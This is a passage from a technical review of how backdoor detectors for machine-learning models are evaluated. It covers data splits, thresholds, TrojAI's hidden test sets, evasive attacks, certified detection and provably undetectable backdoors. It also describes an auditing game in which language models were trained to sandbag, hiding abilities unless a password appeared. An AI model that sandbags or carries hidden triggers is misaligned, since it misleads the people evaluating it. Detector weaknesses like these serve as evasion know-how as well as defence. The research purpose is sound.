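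When an attack is held out, its triggers can still appear in the remaining models. Wang and colleagues drew each model's trigger pattern, size and position at random from a fixed set of options, so models with different attacks may share a pattern. A test on new triggers therefore has to group the models by pattern rather than by attack.

Holding out two properties at once leaves many models unused. The pool contains 216 backdoored models across two datasets and two network designs. To test a detector on a new attack and a new design together, the tester would put the 36 models with both in the test set and develop the detector on the 72 with neither. The remaining 108 share either the attack or the design with the test set, so the tester would have to leave them out of that round.

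Even if a detector does well on all three attacks, only three cases support the claim that it works on new attack types, and an investigator may meet an attack unlike any of them.

### Choosing features, layers and thresholds

Every choice that depends on the labels is part of fitting the detector, even if the tester makes it by looking at a graph. The tester must therefore use only data outside the test set to choose the best layer for a probe, the best weights for a classifier or the threshold with the fewest errors, and to decide whether to drop an awkward model or reverse a score.

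A straightforward solution is to divide the models into three parts. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 80% of their 500 calibration adapters to fit the classifier and the other 20% to choose its threshold. If the highest clean score in that 20% was below the lowest backdoored score, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap:

$$\tau=s_{\text{clean,max}}+\tfrac14\big(s_{\text{backdoored,min}}-s_{\text{clean,max}}\big)$$

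If the scores overlapped, the researchers chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate). Either way, they fixed the threshold before running the detector on the 100 test adapters.

If there are too few models to split into three parts, the tester can use nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside one group of models. An inner loop splits the remaining models to compare layers and settings and choose a threshold. The tester then scores the finished detector on the outer group and repeats the process with the next group. It is fine for different rounds to choose different layers, because the combined score measures how well the whole selection procedure works on new models. If the tester afterwards picked the layer with the best outer score, the outer groups would no longer be held out.

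A threshold can fail on new models even when the scores still perfectly separate backdoored models from clean ones. Lelle trained adapters at three ranks, a setting that determines how many numbers an adapter contains. The weight statistic had an AUROC of 1.0 at each rank, but the threshold chosen at rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Here the defender can simply choose a separate threshold for each rank, because an adapter's configuration file states its rank.

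### TrojAI's three sets of models

In TrojAI, the teams building detectors couldn't see the models their detectors were tested on. Reese and colleagues explain that the testers divided each round's models into three sets. They published the training set for teams to develop their detectors on. They kept the test set on their own servers and accepted submissions roughly every 12 hours. They also withheld a holdout set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

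Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the test models with no network connection. The programme wanted automated detectors, so it did not send the test models to the teams, who could otherwise have inspected them by hand. A separate server ran submissions on a few of the public training models so that teams could fix bugs without using the test set.

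The holdout set was necessary because every leaderboard score reveals something about the test set. Suppose a team has a useless detector and submits 60 random variations of it over a month. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, the best of the 60 would have an AUROC of about 0.63 on average. On a fresh holdout set, that variation would average 0.5. A team that keeps whichever changes raise its score does much the same thing, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Reese and colleagues compare this to manual gradient ascent, which improves a score step by step.

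The testers originally used the holdout set to check for this after each round. When they later kept all rounds open for submissions, they ran it whenever they thought a check was needed. They also released fewer training models over time, and in some later rounds released only one clean and one backdoored model. This made it harder to fit a classifier to a large collection and encouraged detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a single example.

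Other competitions also use hidden test models. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants had to identify backdoored image classifiers in a private set covering several datasets and attacks. The ten best entries were 65% to 79% accurate. Each had only one minute per model, which may explain some of the errors.

### Did TrojAI's detectors overfit?

To measure overfitting, the testers ran the detectors submitted to the February 2021 image-classification round on all three sets. A detector that had memorised the training models would do much better on those than on the other two sets, and one that a team had tuned through repeated submissions would do much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

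Detectors often did better on the training set than on the test and holdout sets. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, well enough to meet the round's target. Another team's last submission showed the same pattern. Choosing between versions by training score would have favored the earlier, worse ones.

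The test scores were not clearly better than the holdout scores, so the testers concluded that teams had not overfitted to the test set. The evidence comes from only one round, and the report illustrates it with graphs for three teams' submissions. This evidence doesn't show that about two submissions a day would be safe in another competition, particularly one with a smaller test set.

To check whether detectors had become too specialised, the testers also ran them on models from other rounds. They used three image-classification rounds, from August 2020 (round 2), December 2020 (round 3) and February 2021 (round 4). The table summarises the results for the more successful teams.

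| Team and round of submission | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| ARM-UCSD, round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 3 | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
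| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 3 | Good for several submissions | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 4 | Good for some submissions | Fair for some submissions | Good |

The testers consider the broader success of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors a sign of progress. That is reasonable, but success on earlier rounds is weaker evidence than success on later ones. The training models from rounds 2 and 3 were public by round 4, so the team could have used them. Only later rounds contain models that didn't exist when a team built its detector, and none of the results on those rounds was good.

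These comparisons used cross-entropy, which penalizes poorly calibrated probabilities even when the ranking is good, so some of the detectors that failed on another round may still have ranked its models fairly well. Recalculating the results with AUROC, which measures only ranking, would show which ones did.

### Mystery shopping with a small pool of models

Few testers can train thousands of models. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes a design that needs fewer. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly hires a company to train an image classifier, using the authority's own data and training recipe. The company might add a backdoor that responds to a whole category of unrelated images, so that the classifier labels pictures of fruit as horses, for example. To check, the authority trains its own clean and backdoored models with the same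 recipe and uses them to set the detector's threshold.

Most of the experiments use 14 clean and 14 backdoored models in a leave-one-out test. For each model, the researchers set the threshold using the other 27 and then classify the one left out. The best settings classified all 28 correctly, giving a Youden's J of 1.0, where random guessing would give 0. The researchers calculate that the 95% confidence interval for this J has a lower limit of 0.80.

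Leaving out one model keeps it from influencing the threshold, but it can still influence the choices made before the threshold is set. The researchers compared five sources of test images, five measures of the distance between two models' outputs and four ways to combine the distances, or 100 combinations. They picked a distance measure and a way of combining distances after seeing the leave-one-out results, then used some of the same models to compare their detector with others. The detector's perfect scores therefore benefit from that choice.

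A later experiment used separate pools. The authority's pool had 90 clean and 90 backdoored models, and the test pool had 25 of each. Of the 25 backdoored test models, 15 came from a company that knew about the detector and trained its models to resemble clean ones. The authority's pool also included models trained this way. The table compares two sources of test images. "Inverted" images are generated from the suspect model and designed to resemble possible backdoor inputs.

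| Test | Ordinary test images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 14 clean and 14 backdoored | J = 1.00 | J = 0.86 |
| Separate pools, 180 models for the threshold and 50 for the test | J = 0.48 | J = 0.72 |

A J of 0.72 means that the detector classified 43 of the 50 test models correctly, and a J of 0.48 means 37. The drop from the top row reflects more than overfitting, because many of the test models were deliberately made harder to detect. But the ranking of the two image sources reversed, so an authority relying on the leave-one-out result would have chosen the worse one.

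A larger pool for setting the threshold helped only a little. Over 500 random draws of 28 models from the 180, the inverted images gave an average J of 0.68. The litmus-pattern detector of Kolouri and colleagues, which needs a large pool, scored 0.28 with all 180 models. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison puts the detector at a disadvantage, because its method is based on the assumption that the training and test models share a trigger.

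The researchers also tested their detector on two more image datasets. With ordinary test images, J was 0.43 on dog breeds and 0.50 on faces. With the best source of images for each dataset, J was 0.79 and 0.71. The researchers argue that the method still works because the authority can choose a different source for each dataset. An authority could do this by comparing the sources on its own models, since it knows which are backdoored. But 0.79 and 0.71 are each the highest of five scores on the same models used to compare the sources, so the authority would need fresh models to find out how well its chosen source works.

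## How far results on planted backdoors carry over to unknown ones

A careful split ensures that the test models are new to the detector, but testers still chose every backdoor in them. The strongest criticism of positive controls is that testers plant convenient backdoors, which a real attacker would not do. A tester wants a backdoor that works at the first attempt, trains quickly and follows a published recipe. An attacker has time for many attempts and needs only a backdoor that works well enough, so they can pick the one that is hardest to find. A detector that finds every planted backdoor might therefore still miss every real one.

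Adding more controls of the same kind doesn't answer this criticism. Finding 59 of 59 controls supports a sensitivity of at least 95% only if future backdoors come from the same source as the controls. Medical tests can often assume this, because nobody redesigns a virus to evade the test. But an attacker can read the paper that describes a detector, may be able to download the detector too, and can then try to build a backdoor that it misses.

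How much this matters depends on how far detection rates move when the backdoors change, and several studies have measured that.

### Backdoors trained outside the usual range

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2024) tested three detectors for text classifiers. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. The third, a meta-classifier that analyzes a model's weights, won the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The paper first tested all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round, half of them backdoored.

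| Detector | Correct on clean models | Correct on backdoored models | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% | 88.5% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% | 76% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% | 84.5% |

They then built their own backdoored models at three levels of training intensity, or how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples. One level was typical of existing benchmarks, one was lower and one was higher. They compared the lower and higher levels with the typical one across 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. Backdoors were harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations at the lower level, and also in 12 at the higher level.

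That count is not very convincing by itself. If a change in training were equally likely to help or hurt a detector, the detector would do worse in 12 or more of 18 comparisons about 12% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. The size of some of the drops is better evidence. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The count may also understate the effect, because PICCOLO already missed nearly all the typical backdoors on one dataset and had little room to get worse.

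These experiments tested the detectors only on backdoored models, so they don't show how many clean models the detectors would flag. But retraining the backdoored models can't change how a detector classifies clean ones, so if the thresholds stayed the same, the drops in detection are real losses of sensitivity.

The meta-classifier's training set contained models trained at the usual intensities, and some of the unusual models had weight statistics far from any in that set. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities, which takes little compute for small models. Their evidence comes from one base model, RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards, and from backdoors that only cause misclassification.

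TrojAI's final report supports the finding with a larger collection of detectors. In a sensitivity analysis, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to changes in network design and source dataset but extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training epochs, model accuracy and trigger characteristics. The report attributes this to the effort teams put into tuning their detectors for each round.

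### What researchers test their defences on

Abad and colleagues show in their review that the usual controls are narrow. They read every paper on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, added two older defences that many papers use for comparison, and recorded how each of the 183 defences had been tested. These include methods that clean training data or repair models, as well as detectors.

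More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories). In the review's conclusion, this becomes "only" on these two datasets, but the introduction's version, without "only", is more plausible because most papers used about three datasets. About 20% used ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories). Most papers tried between one and five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021.

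About 58% of the papers tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to get past it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures seem to contradict the review's introduction, which states that such tests almost never happen. Still, about four in ten papers give no evidence on whether their defence withstands such an attacker, which is the question that matters most here. Most papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, although this omission has become less common over the years.

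To find out whether these gaps matter, the reviewers ran over 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. Even without an attack, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, ranged from 82.4% with one defence to 3.6% with another. Reporting only the fall in attack success could make the second defence look excellent.

Results on an easy dataset didn't reliably predict results on a hard one. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K. MetaSift, which looks for clean examples in poisoned training data, left CIFAR-100 models with a clean accuracy of about 12%, yet it was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. A defence that works against difficult attacks can also fail against easy ones. For example, a defence that clusters the training data left the simple BadNets attack with a success rate of 93.8%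 on CIFAR-100. A test set therefore needs simple backdoors as well as sophisticated ones.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. This may also explain why they found defences highly sensitive to network design and dataset, whereas TrojAI's detectors mostly were not. TrojAI's teams, by contrast, had examples from each round to tune their detectors on.

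A smaller experiment in the review tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on sets of ten poisoned models. Detection rates were high for two attacks, but the detectors missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels. On MNIST, the backdoors from two of the attacks barely worked, so low detection rates for them were weak evidence against the detectors.

Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested three well-known detectors on backdoors of exactly the kind that each claims to find. They proved that Neural Cleanse can't work on a classifier with two categories. It looks for a category whose candidate trigger is unusually small. With only two triggers, of sizes $t_1<t_2$, the median size is the midpoint and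 both are equally far from it, so the anomaly index is always

$$\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826\times(t_2-t_1)/2}\approx 0.67$$

This is below the detector's threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse labels every two-category classifier as clean. Experiments on traffic signs or faces would not reveal this problem.

Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on larger networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset, using small, simple triggers that worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly in only one combination. It flagged both models in two combinations and passed both in the other five. One pair per combination is too few to estimate error rates, but the results show that a detector's published score may not hold on a different network.

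### Large models and other kinds of AI

TrojAI provides the broadest evidence on how detectors transfer, because it covered images, text, reinforcement learning and malware detection. Teams could often keep their general approach when they moved to a new kind of AI, but each move took significant work, and the resulting detector had to be validated again. In the programme's cross-round tests, detectors often failed on another round's models even when the kind of AI was the same.

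For large language models, Reese and colleagues go further, writing that the number of possible prompts and the subtlety of new triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Four teams had a perfect AUROC in the language-model round of April 2024, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because the official test set in that round contained fixed trigger phrases that almost always worked. The claim about subtle triggers may well be right, but the programme did little to test it, and Reese and colleagues describe its work on sophisticated language-model backdoors as introductory.

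The report also lists what TrojAI covered only partly or not at all: models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models, AI agents, and audio and speech. Many models that organisations now use fall into at least one of these groups. A detector's TrojAI score is weak evidence of how well it works on these models, however large the test set.

### Testing more kinds of backdoor

Testers can respond by planting a wider range of backdoors. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested a detector on more than 10,000 image classifiers with 14 types of attack. Their detector mixes the internal activations typical of two categories and measures how much of one it takes to change the network's answer. In backdoored models, some of these amounts are abnormally high or low.

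BARBIE improved on the average detection rate of seven other detectors by about 17% for backdoors that work on any image, and by about 43% for those whose trigger differs from image to image. Testing only the first kind would have missed most of the difference between the detectors. BARBIE's average detection rate against adaptive attacks was 99.98%, but its developers ran those attacks themselves, and all the models were trained on four small image datasets.

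A tester who plants several kinds of backdoor has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a detector finds 90% of one kind, 60% of another and 20% of a third. Its overall sensitivity is 57% if the tester plants equal numbers of each, but that figure depends on the mix. An attacker who knows the detector's weaknesses will use the third kind, so against that attacker the sensitivity is 20%. The average is a reasonable guide only if attackers choose backdoors without regard to the detector.

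The lowest figure can also understate a detector's sensitivity, since small groups produce low figures by chance. If a detector's true sensitivity is 90% for each of five kinds of backdoor and the tester trains ten models of each, the lowest of the five results will average about 78% over repeated tests. A tester who wants to report the worst case should use the first results only to identify the weakest kind, then measure sensitivity on newly trained models of that kind.

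The controls should vary in strength as well as type, because TrojAI's best language-model detectors gave very different results once the triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gains from combining detectors didn't always carry over to the holdout models.

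None of this removes the criticism completely. All 14 attacks in the BARBIE test were already known, and a tester can't plant a kind of backdoor that nobody has thought of.

### Blind tests with a separate team

In a blind test, someone else chooses the backdoors, preferably someone who wants the detector to fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. The sandbagging models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which worked much like a backdoor trigger except that it restored good performance.

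A red team of three or four people trained five models, some sandbagging and some benign. A blue team of similar size had to work out which were which without knowing how the red team had trained them, and a referee enforced the rules. Several of those rules would suit a test of backdoor detectors:

- Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant, which ruled out positive controls that didn't work.
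- A benign model could not score more than five points below the model it came from on any task, so it really was a negative control.
- The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier blind auditing games didn't let the red team design benign models for this purpose.
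- The blue team had to state its confidence. To win, it needed at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, no more than 50% for each benign model, and understandable evidence for every accusation.

The teams first played a trial game with simple models, mainly to check the handover and look for information leaks. The blue team had 40 person-hours and missed one of the two sandbagging models. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three benign ones, so it classified only one of the five models correctly.

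The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and could now also train the models. Training on a single correct example from a task restored the hidden ability in the sandbagging models, and the team found the sandbagging model it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the final tally was two out of five.

Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the blue team did worse than guessing. But a method that was right about 90% of such models would do that badly only about once in 2,200 games. A small blind test can therefore rule out a high success rate on the models that the red team built, though five correct answers would have proved little.

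In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor also didn't know which models were which and got all five right, but nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide. The two studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hiding. The comparison does suggest that blinding the auditor isn't enough, and that the team planting the behaviour also needs a reason to make it hard to find.

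Results obtained after the answers are known deserve less weight. After the game, both teams tried further methods, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods, because a team with limited time can try only a few methods and settings.

A blind test is easier to organise for an automated detector. The developer hands over a finished program with a fixed threshold, and a separate team trains the models, checks that the backdoors work and keeps the answers secret. TrojAI's hidden test sets worked similarly, and the testers could include triggers that the developers had never seen. The test backdoors still depend on what the separate team considers likely and has the time and imagination to build.

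### Detection with a guarantee

Certified detection proves that a detector will flag every backdoor that meets a stated condition, rather than testing it on a sample of backdoors. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li present what they describe as the first certified detector, for image classifiers with $K$ categories.

The detector takes one image $x_k$ from each category that the model classifies correctly, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records the share $p_j(x_k)$ of noisy copies that the model puts in each category $j$. It then averages these shares over the $K$ images and keeps the largest average:

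$$L=\max_j\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_j(x_k)$$

In a clean model, noisy copies of an image mostly stay in their own category, so $L$ is not far above $1/K$. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger enlarges the region for the attacker's target category. Noise then pushes images from many categories into that region, which raises $L$.

To set a threshold $\tau$, the tester trains $N$ clean models with the same network design as the suspect model, using only a small set of clean data, and computes $L$ for each. If the tester discards the $m$ highest values as outliers and uses a significance level $\alpha$, $\tau$ is the value in position $N-m-\lfloor\alpha(N-m+1)\rfloor$, counting from the lowest. With 100 models, no outliers and a significance level of 5%, $\tau$ is the 95th-lowest value. The detector flags a model if its $L$ is above $\tau$.

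The guarantee depends on two properties of the backdoor. $\Delta$ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. $r$ is the trigger's robustness, the share of noisy triggered copies that still end up in the target category, taken for the image where it is lowest. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the detector is certain to flag the model when

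$$\Delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(r)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time is covered if its size is below 1.64. One that survives 60% of the time is covered only below 0.25, and one that survives half the time or less isn't covered at all.

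If the tester trains enough of these clean models, the false positive rate also stays below approximately $\alpha+(1-\alpha)m/N$, where $m/N$ is the fraction of values the tester discards as outliers. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 5% if the tester discards none and 24% if the tester discards a fifth. The limit assumes that $L$ tends to be higher for the tester's clean models than for clean models trained on more data, which held on all four datasets in the paper.

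The table compares the share of backdoored models that the detector flagged with the share that met the condition. The random triggers had a size of at most 0.75, and the square patches were the kind used in BadNets.

| Dataset | Random triggers, flagged | Random triggers, guaranteed | Square patch, flagged | Square patch, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 90% | 15% |
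| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 95% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 75% | 25% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures for random triggers are the best results from a range of settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. For square patches, the guarantee covers far fewer backdoors than the detector finds, because a visible patch changes the image too much. The false positive rate in the square-patch tests was 0% for traffic signs and house numbers, but 25% for CIFAR-10.

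The condition applies even to triggers that nobody has tried, unlike a score on planted backdoors. If the detector doesn't flag a model, the model has no backdoor that meets the condition, barring sampling error in the noise test. But an investigator doesn't know $\Delta$ or $r$ for a backdoor that may not exist, so the result can't show that the model is clean. The method also doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or targets, and it can't detect some subtle triggers that differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues argue that the subtle triggers they tested are fragile and that adding noise to each input would disable them, but this would defend against the backdoor without detecting it.

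### Backdoors that no practical detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no detector can catch every backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

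The paper compares the backdoored classifier with one that the agreed training procedure would have produced honestly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial in the size of the problem) can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. Any detector that runs within this limit therefore has a sensitivity almost equal to its false positive rate, and a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

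The proofs cover two situations, with different assumptions:

| | Detector can only query the model | Detector can examine the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple types of network built on random features |
| What the attacker controls | The finished classifier | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What must be hard to compute | Forging a digital signature | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data |

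The first result is very general, but it applies to a customer who can only send inputs to a classifier on someone else's server, not to the detectors in TrojAI, which could read the model's weights. The second result is much stronger, because the attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and the detector has access to everything. But it covers networks in which training adjusts only part of the model on top of random features, and the paper leaves open whether other popular training methods allow the same thing. The paper's summary says that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is broader than what it proves for detectors that can read the weights.

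These results don't contradict certified detection. A fast detector always flags a backdoor that meets the condition for the guarantee, so such a backdoor is detectable unless the detector flags honest models just as often. With that exception, an undetectable backdoor must use triggers that are too large or too fragile for the guarantee to cover.

The theory means that a detector's score on planted backdoors, however varied they are, can't be treated as its sensitivity to all backdoors. Every practical detector would also score about 50% on a test set of provably undetectable backdoors and their honest counterparts, so such a set couldn't be used to compare detectors. If a detector scored well above 50%, the most likely explanation would be that the tester built one of the two classes incorrectly.

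The usual way of building positive controls can't produce this worst case. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the model learns to recognise its triggers from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training to produce a model that recognises them too. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

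This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an investigator with an unknown model doesn't have. But it separates ordinary poisoning from attacks in which someone controls the training randomness or modifies the weights directly. Positive controls made by poisoning labels can represent the first group but provide little evidence about the second.

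Against the second group, a customer can try to make a backdoor less likely. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also helps only customers who are buying computing power, because those who rely on the company to design the training have no agreed procedure to check.
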